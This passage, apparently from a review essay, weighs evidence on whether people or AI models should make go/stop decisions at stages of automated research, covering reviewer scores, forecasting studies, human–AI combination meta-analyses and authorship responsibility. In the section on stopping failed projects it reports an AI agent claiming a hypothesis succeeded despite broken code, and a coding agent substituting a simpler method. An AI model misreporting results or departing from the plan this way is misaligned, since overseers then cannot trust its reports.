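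*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. On 200 human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on a ten-point scale, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points. When AI agents reviewed 117 AI-written papers with access to the code and logs, the average scores fell for all three systems that had written them.

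Liu and colleagues used a stricter method in another part of their study. On 25 topics, two AI reviewers examined the code and logs as well as the written analysis. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, a much smaller gap than in the test on ten topics. Most of the gain came from better analysis of the results, while the score for running the experiments hardly changed. The second version of The AI Scientist scored 0.419 with the same underlying model, so on this measure the design of the system mattered about three times as much as the guidance.

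Running the system again can also improve the results. When Liu and colleagues ran the automatic mode three times on each topic and kept the best paper, the selected papers had a mean quality of 5.62, and three out of ten were accepted. Gate-Only had a lower mean quality, 5.03, but five accepted papers. Choosing the highest of three scores favours lucky grades, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards the reruns.

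A run costs about $3 to $15 in model usage, so two reruns cost $6 to $30. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the same money would buy about 2 to 12 minutes of review. A fair test of human gates would let the automatic system spend as much on extra runs as the reviewers cost.

### Gates in economic theory

Zhu and colleagues tested pAI-Econ-claude, the system for building economic theories, by comparing complete projects with and without gates. They ran each of five tasks both ways, with the same short prompt and the same model. An AI evaluator and a human economist then scored the papers without knowing which system had produced them. The economist knew the authors but had not helped design the system or run the test.

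The evaluators rated usefulness from 1 to 5 (higher is better) and error severity from 0 to 3 (lower is better).

| Task | Usefulness, gated | Usefulness, ungated | Errors, gated | Errors, ungated | Both evaluators preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and household registration | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 1.40 | Ungated |
| Drug procurement | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.80 | Gated |
| Nutrition policy | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.10 | 1.50 | Gated |
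| Nutrition labels on candy | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 1.40 | Gated |
| Farming and food policy | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.80 | Gated |
| Mean | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.16 | 1.58 | Gated in 4 of 5 |

The evaluators agreed on every ranking, but there were only five tasks. If a coin toss had decided each one, there would still be a 37.5% chance of one side or the other winning at least four. The candy task, with its planted false premise, also favoured the gated system. Without that task, the average advantage in usefulness falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

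The records show that real errors were found at the gates. In the drug procurement task, a search for counterexamples disproved a general claim, and the final paper limited it to particular cases. In the nutrition policy task, subsidies seemed to work better than cash transfers until a numerical check showed that the software had stopped at a suboptimal solution. The correct calculation put transfers ahead. But several proofs still had gaps at the end, and the gated papers averaged only 2.5 out of 5 for proof soundness.

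The gated system lost the education task, where two errors remained despite the gates' warnings. Its threshold for when a policy should change was inconsistent, and a claim about welfare needed more conditions. The system's narrower model therefore left out some of the economics without making the argument sounder.

This trade-off also appeared, in a milder form, across the five tasks. The gated papers scored 1.1 points higher for internal consistency but 0.3 points lower for testable predictions. Gates that look for logical errors may lead a system to produce a neater theory that explains less.

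The gates were only one of several differences between the two versions. The gated system also had a library of standard economic models and received more help from an expert. It used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the researchers' AI usage allowance as the ungated system. Even the low end of that range would have let the ungated system attempt the task four times and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any one component and have not shown the system to be cost-effective.

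### Trials with live researchers

In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a system that carries a person's research idea through to a report. In automatic mode, it works without further help. In checkpointed mode, a researcher reviews the output of each subtask, such as the literature review or the experiment, and either lets the system continue (go) or gives it notes and has it repeat the subtask (redo).

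Each participant guided one paper on their own topic and one on a topic from a list. Their average ratings differ by multiples of a quarter point, which suggests only about four people took part.

Outside reviewers gave the guided papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the automatic ones. The guided papers on listed topics, which are a closer comparison, averaged 4.5. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9. Using human reviewers makes the scores more credible, because AI reviewers had given the automatic papers an average of 6.1.

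The published breakdown of this gain compares the guided papers, which relied mostly on OpenAI's o1-mini, with the average of automatic papers from three models. Compared with the automatic papers from o1-mini alone, the guided papers scored 0.68 points higher for soundness and 0.53 higher for clarity on a four-point scale, but only 0.05 higher for significance and 0.07 lower for contribution to the field. The checkpoints seem to have made the papers more careful without leading to more important research questions.

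The researchers who guided the papers rated the experiments at 2.38 out of 5, lower than the 3.2 that reviewers gave the experiments in o1-mini's automatic papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. Someone with a detailed plan may also judge the result more harshly than a stranger would. The models in this trial date from 2024, and current ones may follow notes better or need fewer of them.

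A newer trial found larger effects from detailed human direction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent at Meta create benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for AI models. The tasks were meant to be difficult but fair, so a benchmark was considered better when the tested models scored lower on it. AI judges also checked that the tasks were valid, since broken tasks would produce low scores too.

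Without human direction, the agent chose its own subject and built a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a person's one-sentence description of the goal, and 65.9 on the version for which a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. The same added direction lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4, on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed.

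The comparison with the unaided run is weak because both the subject and the amount of guidance changed. The comparison between short and detailed directions is better, although the detailed version also included the selected sources. This second comparison suggests that approving a general aim at the problem-choice gate adds much less than specifying how to carry it out.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to a controlled experiment. An agent was building a benchmark about hidden bugs in training code, and after five rounds the tasks were still too easy. The researchers split the project into two copies with identical histories. One copy continued alone. The other received three instructions from a person:

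- give the models a job lasting several hours;
- build the tasks from complete source files instead of excerpts;
- grade each repair by testing how the code behaves.

A model called Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the unaided version and 64.2 on the guided one. A model that had not helped build the benchmark scored 83.8 and 48.8. Because the two copies shared everything up to the split, the guidance is a likely cause of the difference. But this was a single project, and the researchers stepped in after it had stalled, when help is likely to be most valuable. Muse Spark also built the tasks, attempted them and judged their validity, so it might have missed the same faults in each role.

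*PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people help most when a run has stalled. An AI judge gave one of its human-guided papers 7.0 out of 10. A completed automatic paper on a different topic scored 6.5 according to the table, although the text reports a tie at 7.0. Another automatic run had stopped after a feasibility check, and its draft scored 3.0. This is weak evidence because the papers are few and cover different topics, but it agrees with the result of the split project.

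People may also have more to offer on the purpose of a study than on its engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents ran hundreds of experiments with only logistical help from people. In one of them, a human expert's main criticism was that the work didn't make clear why the property it studied mattered. In its own final review, the agent instead criticized the work for making a claim about measurement but no clear claim about control. A gate at problem choice would have been a good time to raise the expert's concern.

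### Stopping failed projects

Most of these trials tested guidance, so they provide little evidence on the decision to end a project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is a rare account of people making that decision. The researchers took four machine-learning ideas through a pipeline of AI agents. Three failed and one led to a published paper. The pipeline had an agent for revising failed work, but the researchers seldom used it and ended most of the failed experiments themselves.

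One of the failed projects tested a new way of training an AI system to predict what will happen in its environment. The code passed along zeros instead of the real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The standard method used for comparison performed 95% below its published level. The agent running the experiment still reported that the hypothesis had succeeded, and continuing to a paper on that basis would have been a clear false go.

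But the pipeline's evaluation agent also detected this failure. It rated the experiment's fidelity to the plan as low and recommended rebuilding the experiment before testing the idea again. A machine gate that acted on this evaluation could also have stopped the work.

People at an earlier gate had approved another project that later failed. Before the experiment, outside experts warned that the idea would be difficult to build and need a lot of computing power. The researchers went ahead because the experts also thought it worth pursuing, but neither they nor the agents changed the plan to address the warnings. The training completed less than 1% of its planned steps in an hour, and the coding agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one.

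The successful project began as a method for detecting attempts to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The method did not work, so the revision agent proposed studying why it failed. A person then had to point out unusable output that the agents had missed. The resulting paper was one of 48 chosen from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors. An AI agent saved the project by deciding to redo the work, and human review made the evidence more reliable.

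Trehan and Chopra had no comparison group without human decisions and did not continue the stopped projects to see what would have happened. Their account shows that it was right to stop some of the experiments in their existing form, but not how many of the ideas might have worked on another attempt, so the rate of false stops is unknown.

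## How well do people judge at each gate, compared with AI?

A gate pays for itself if the bad work it stops would have cost more than the review and the good work it stops by mistake. For an average project, its worth is

*b* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *b*) × *f* × *G* − *c*

where

- *b* is the share of projects that are bad;
- *s* is the share of bad projects that the decider stops;
- *f* is the share of good projects that the decider wrongly stops;
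- *L* is the saving from stopping a bad project;
- *G* is the loss from stopping a good one;
- *c* is the cost of the gate.

The simpler rule given earlier for placing a gate left out false stops. That is reasonable if the decider can only ask for repairs, but not if the decider can end the project.

In an invented example, 30% of projects are bad, and the decider stops 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Stopping a bad project saves $10,000, losing a good one costs $15,000, and the gate costs $500. The gate's worth per project is

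(0.3 × 0.7 × $10,000) − (0.7 × 0.1 × $15,000) − $500 = $550

If the decider can't tell good projects from bad and stops 30% of each, the saving falls to $900, the loss rises to $3,150, and the gate loses $2,750 per project. With these costs, a decider who is equally accurate on good and bad projects must be right just over 81% of the time for the gate to break even.

A gate can also look useful even when the decider has no judgement. If 90% of the projects were bad, stopping 30% of them at random would be worth $1,750 per project, but only because the average project loses money. Stopping all of them would save much more. To find out how good its deciders are, an organisation should therefore compare *s* with *f* instead of counting the money saved.

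Few studies measure *s* and *f* directly. Many give people or AI models two proposals and count how often they pick the better one. This shows whether they can tell good proposals from bad ones, but not how good a proposal must be for them to let it proceed. On the evidence so far, the best AI models match or beat experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. People may still be better at choosing problems, but experts agree so little about which problems are worth choosing that this advantage is hard to establish.

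### Problem choice

Experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs, and then scored the proposals again. *TASTE* measured how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

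Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time overall, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence. In the rest, a second pair of researchers was at least as likely to reverse the choice as to confirm it.

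Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% of disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A further 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, 9% because someone did not know about relevant earlier work, and 6% because the text confused both readers. Clearer deliverables could prevent many of the disagreements in these last three groups.

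To compare people with AI, the researchers used 92 pairs of proposals that one person, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that their colleagues would agree with that person's preference 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two people agreed 83% of the time.

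These pairs favour people because the selection removed most of the cases on which researchers disagree. The answers counted as correct are also only other researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so if the researchers preferred the project that would have been less successful, a model that picked the other one would be marked wrong.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, at 69%, which implies it got most of the 18 same-question pairs wrong. On same-question pairs, the models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, even though their instructions warned against this. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but whoever decides at this gate often has to choose between several ideas for the same goal, so it would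 be worth having a model judge them both with and without the goal in its prompt.

Journal editors also struggle when their judgments can be checked against an outside answer. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced each of 120 recent management papers to a short pitch containing only the paper's question and theory. Judges guessed which of four journal tiers had published each paper. The human judges were 48 editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers.

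| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Leading AI models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Best leading AI model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Small AI model trained on past journal decisions | 59.2% |

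The majority votes exclude ties. Combining several opinions helped more than seniority did, since the juniors' vote was about as accurate as the editors'.

Six of the 11 leading models never put any pitch in the lowest tier. If that tier meant "stop", a gate using one of these models would stop nothing (*s* = 0) but still cost money. General-purpose models did much better when comparing two pitches. GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher-tier journal 78.7% of the time, and a model trained on past decisions did so 84.3% of the time. An organisation that wants AI advice at this gate should probably ask the model to compare pitches rather than grade them individually.

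But journal tier is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Editors also choose papers for their methods and results, which the pitches left out, and a model trained on editors' decisions may also learn any bias they have against unusual work.

Gong and colleagues found that an expert's confidence, career stage and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy. The agreement among confident researchers in the AI safety study is therefore less reassuring, because people can become more confident and agree more without being right more often. The trained models' confidence was a better guide, with accuracy averaging 94.6% across eight social sciences on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Such a model could judge the pitches it is most confident about and leave the rest to people, if journal tier is a reasonable stand-in for what the organisation wants.

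### Coming up with the problems

A decider can only choose from the ideas on the list, so it also matters whether AI proposes good ones. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Andy Hall and Andy Myers (2026) tested this in American politics with an evaluation called SnyderBench. They asked each of 19 models for 15 proposals. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question mattered more.

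Nearly all the 2026 models beat Snyder's papers on design, but the models' questions mostly lost to those in the papers. The human graders, who were PhD candidates, did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. The models may therefore judge questions poorly, or the graders may have no shared standard. Hall and Myers leave both possibilities open.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with what researchers did next. AI agents read the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study measured how closely these matched papers from 2026, and used how closely the 2026 papers matched one another as the human level. The AI proposals reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They matched human papers on the problem much more often than on the method.

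Eleven reviewers did not seem to think the agents had found many good ideas that people had missed. Such ideas could have explained a low match. The reviewers read 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which, and gave the AI proposals an average of 50 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 71 for the papers. The gap was widest for ideas with no counterpart in the other group, at 47 against 72.

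Several things weaken this result. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so they often recognised them and may have marked them down for it. The papers described ideas that had already worked well enough for someone to write them up. The six models were also mostly small or cheap, so the study provides little evidence of what the strongest current models would propose. Even so, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the best-rated models, scored higher than the papers for soundness and contribution.

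If AI ideas do fail more often, the share of bad projects (*b*) is higher and a good decider at this gate is worth more. In the invented example above, raising *b* from 30% to 50% increases the gate's value from $550 to $2,250.

### Predicting which idea will work

Some studies avoid the problem of taste by asking which of two methods will score higher in an experiment. That question has a correct answer, and experts are surprisingly bad at predicting it.

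In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts to judge which of two methods from conference papers had performed better. The experts saw 45 pairs of methods about language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, was right on only 60%. An AI system trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers scored 64.4%.

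The system beat the experts' majority vote by only seven pairs out of 45, which could be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that it can predict results, although no experts attempted that set. Each expert matched the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected if all five had guessed at random.

Ordinary models did poorly without the special training, with GPT-4.1 scoring about 52%. An AI answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times when shown the pair in each order. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% may reflect some ability.

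People may have done badly partly because impressive mathematics misled them. When the more mathematically complex method in a pair was the worse one, the experts often chose it anyway, while the trained system was much less affected. A decider could ask for a plain description of what each method changes before looking at the equations.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past results, the model picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The study had no human judges, so it is evidence that training on outcomes helps, but not that AI beats people.

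Judging an idea before anyone has tried it may be especially risky when an AI wrote it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Review scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the experts' ideas after people had tried them. Earlier studies had found settings in which reviewers considered AI ideas more novel than human ones, so a decider who relies on first impressions may let too many AI ideas through.

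Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas from this line of work, and it was 63.6% accurate. At that accuracy, a gate with the costs in the opening example would lose money. But the system's predictions can still help decide which ideas to try first. A good idea ranked too low is then delayed rather than stopped, so *G* is much smaller.

### Experiment launch

The strongest evidence that AI can match expert judgement is in experiment design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Either a person or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent carried them out, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

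The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Most of this uncertainty comes from which problems were chosen, because there were so few. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt.

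At $282 a run, as with CodeScientist's cheap experiments, a human launch gate would often cost more than it could save.

These problems were fixed in advance and came with a quick, reliable score, which made good experiments easier to recognise. In a harder version of four problems, the researchers hid the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, then fell from 1.12 times the expert standard for efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts could see the score when they worked, so the drop does not show that people would have done better without it. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

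Neither the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' solutions contained an original component. The best AI attempts mostly combined or adapted known methods. This comparison is a good match for the filter experiment described earlier, but a weaker guide to research that needs a new approach.

Designing a series of experiments also differs from approving one plan, because the researcher in these tests could learn from each result, while the decider at a launch gate has to judge the plan before there are any results. A separate test, taken only by models, came closer to that task. It asked them to predict an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

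SnyderBench agrees with these results: its graders preferred the study designs of nearly every 2026 model to Snyder's. But many of the papers used for comparison are decades old, and Snyder's designs had to work with real data, while the graders judged the models' designs without testing them on any.

AI does much worse at choosing laboratory experiments in biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Across the five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying something and 21% on criteria about choosing or ranking options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

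In one case, a compound had set off an unusually strong early signal in dying cells, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would answer this, but ranked it second. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

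The researchers tried the same kind of hint on five decisions, and it corrected all five. A brief comment from a person at the launch gate might be very valuable, but whoever wrote these hints already knew what the laboratory had decided. Someone seeing the records for the first time might have missed the same point.

The study had no human participants, so it is unclear how many criteria an outside biologist would have met. The laboratory's decision served as the correct answer, although another choice might have worked just as well. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses the tasks expose.

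In another study, Anthropic examined 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude on a real project. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of comparisons and the later Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

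Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had made a poor choice, so this does not mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement overall. Even on these known mistakes, Mythos Preview failed to improve on the person's choice about a third of the time. People at a gate also don't know in advance which of their decisions will be mistakes. They could ask for a second opinion every time, but they would then have to know when to accept it.

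### Interpretation

There is little evidence comparing people with AI at interpreting results. In the most direct comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn read records of the attempts in their study and found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

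Suppose the scores of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a new filter beats the old one by 0.4 points in a single run of each. If the variation follows a bell curve, a new filter no better than the old one would still show a gain at least that large about 29% of the time. Averaging three runs of each filter lowers that chance to about 16%, and averaging ten lowers it to about 4%.

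Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how often each side made this mistake, and they compared the model with the strongest human attempts instead of typical ones. Opus 5.5 still beat the experts overall. But Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen problems with little random variation in the scoring, so careless interpretation probably did less harm than it would in noisier research. A machine gate could remove much of the human advantage by rejecting any claimed gain not backed by repeat runs.

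The laboratory study offers some evidence about AI but none about people. Agents had a 47% pass rate on the easiest type of criterion, so Reilly and colleagues are generous in saying that agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments. The pass rate was 33% on criteria about qualifying a claim, which are closer to what a decider does at this gate.

People are unreliable here too. Outside reviewers accepted seven CodeScientist findings that did not hold up. They saw only the papers, so their errors may be due more to what they were given than to their judgement. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same code, logs and draft conclusion, then repeat the experiments to see who was right.

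### Adoption

The evidence on adoption is even thinner, and the best of it concerns software changes, not research results. Anthropic uses an AI reviewer to check each proposed change to its code. The company ran this reviewer on older changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed these bugs.

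This suggests that *s* in the formula is about one third for a particularly difficult group of bad changes. Anthropic does not report *f*, the share of sound changes that the reviewer would have stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of changes contain a serious bug and the reviewer flags a third of those along with 5% of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it would catch about three bugs and raise about 50 false alarms. The review could still be worthwhile if a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss and an incident affects millions of users, but a flag would be a poor reason to reject a change automatically.

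The test also included only bugs that engineers had missed. It does not show how many bugs the AI would have missed among those that engineers caught, so it supports adding an AI reviewer more than replacing the human one.

Adopting a research result also requires a prediction about conditions that the experiment did not cover. Anthropic reports no forecasts by people or AI models of how its weak-to-strong method would do on Claude Sonnet 4, so the disappointing trial does not show whether people or AI would have judged better. Recording both sets of forecasts before each trial would be an easy way to find out. An organisation might still keep a person in charge of adoption for reasons other than accuracy, but it would know how often that person was right.

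## Should people keep the decision where AI judges better?

If an AI model judges research more accurately than the people at a gate, there is a simple argument for removing the people:

1. The AI's decisions are more accurate than the person's.
2. Overruling the AI therefore makes the decisions worse.
3. Waiting for the person costs time.
4. So the human gate does harm.

The first premise is probably true for some decisions, such as choosing experiments for a well-defined problem, and unproven for others, such as choosing the problem. The third is nearly always true, but the burden varies. In a survey of over 600 scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026), respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for checking AI output. Pausing at problem choice delays little if dozens of approved ideas are already waiting for an experiment. Pausing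 at interpretation is a greater burden because it uses the time of people who already have too much to check.

The second premise has been the subject of hundreds of experiments, though few of them involved research decisions.

### Evidence on combined decisions

Early evidence suggested that keeping people in the decision worsens results where AI judges better. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone where the AI was the better judge, and 0.46 above people alone where people were better. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing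 the AI's output, much as at a human gate with AI advice.

The AI alone was right 73% of the time on two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to leave the decision to the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help, so the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

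More capable AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all involving generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Both estimates may slightly overstate the shortfall, because the better one was picked after the results were known, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests asking the person at a gate about the things the AI judges worst, rather than for a second opinion on everything.

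The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each decision. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the outcome, the combination fell 0.31 short. When they got both, it came out 0.30 ahead, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Someone at a research gate usually gets poor feedback, because projects that were wrongly stopped stay hidden. An organisation could improve that feedback by running a few of the stopped projects anyway.

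People working with AI can also beat AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI models and got 81.7% right. Picking the better AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right, and people alone got just over a third right. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers.

The order in which people and AI judge matters too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a system in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, including medical images and news headlines, the tie-break system was 4.45 percentage points more accurate. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

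But the tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The system did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. At a gate where wrongly letting a project proceed could be disastrous, ordinary advice might still be safer.

The most direct evidence on overruling comes from courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrules were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. It may therefore be better to find out who overrules well than to give everyone the same power to overrule, or none at all.

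### Why a less accurate decision can be better

Letting a person overrule the AI can be worthwhile even if the person is usually wrong to do so, because approving a bad project and stopping a good one rarely do equal harm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects are bad. The AI judges 80% of projects correctly and the person 70%, and their errors are independent. The AI alone would let through 560 good projects and 60 bad ones.

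If the person can veto those 620 projects, they stop 42 of the bad ones but also 168 of the good ones. Four out of five vetoes are wrong, and the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to about 67%. Leaving aside the resources spent on the review, the veto is still worth having if a false go does more than four times as much harm as a false stop.

Neither the second premise nor the conclusion follows from the step before it. Instead of giving a person a veto, an organisation could tell the AI to be stricter, which might stop the same bad projects while losing fewer good ones. The veto is most useful when the person notices problems that a stricter AI would still miss.

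### Values and acceptable risk

Some decisions at a gate are not predictions. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They still want people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. They compare this to an election, where announcing an AI's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain to be correct.

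Suppose an AI correctly estimates that a new data filter would raise a model's test scores by two points but has an 8% chance of making the model noticeably worse at conversation. Even a perfectly accurate estimate doesn't determine whether that risk is acceptable.

However, people can settle it in advance by writing a 5% limit into the gate's criteria for software to apply. Heidari and Mohseni accept this kind of delegation for routine choices, provided people set the standards and keep real authority to reject proposals. Their argument therefore supports having people control the criteria at every gate, but make the decision only when a project raises something the criteria do not cover.

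The election comparison also has limits. At a company's gate, one manager decides, and the people affected by a new model have no vote. When a decision affects many outsiders, the argument may call for much wider consultation than a gate provides.

### Someone to answer for the result

A person must take responsibility for an AI's mistakes because the AI cannot. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) say scientists must oversee the agents, disclose what they did, and answer for the research after publication. They want people substantially involved early on and at the crucial decision points. They consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing its output, and US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness even without intent. They acknowledge that there is no precedent for such a case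 when an AI committed the misconduct.

Resnik and colleagues also consider the objection that so much oversight defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. They reply partly that current agents make mistakes and do not always follow instructions. That reason will weaken if agents improve, and Resnik and colleagues expect that some work, such as molecular screening, might become highly automated. Their other reason, that somebody has to be accountable for a false result, does not depend on how good the agents are.

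Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI cannot answer for a paper but argues that science does not really require authors to do so. One of his proposals would make each author responsible only for their own contribution. His argument is a good objection to some authorship rules, since few members of a large collaboration could defend every part of its papers. But the proposal does not settle who should correct a false result when an AI produced the faulty part.

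People can be accountable for a result without having approved it in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that responsibility should depend on a person's control, knowledge of the risk, ability to prevent harm, and formal duties. It recommends mapping who is responsible for what and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. A lab head could then explain an error, correct the paper and withdraw the data without having approved every experiment. A gate is still useful when a correction would come too late.

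AI advice can also make it unclear who made a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency made bail judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If the same thing happens in research, a person may approve a doubtful project because they can later point to the AI's advice. This would be harder if they had to give their verdict and reasons before seeing the AI's.

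### Errors that AI models share

An AI model often fixes the errors it can recognise before the work reaches a gate, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones it cannot recognise. A reviewer built on the same model may miss them too.

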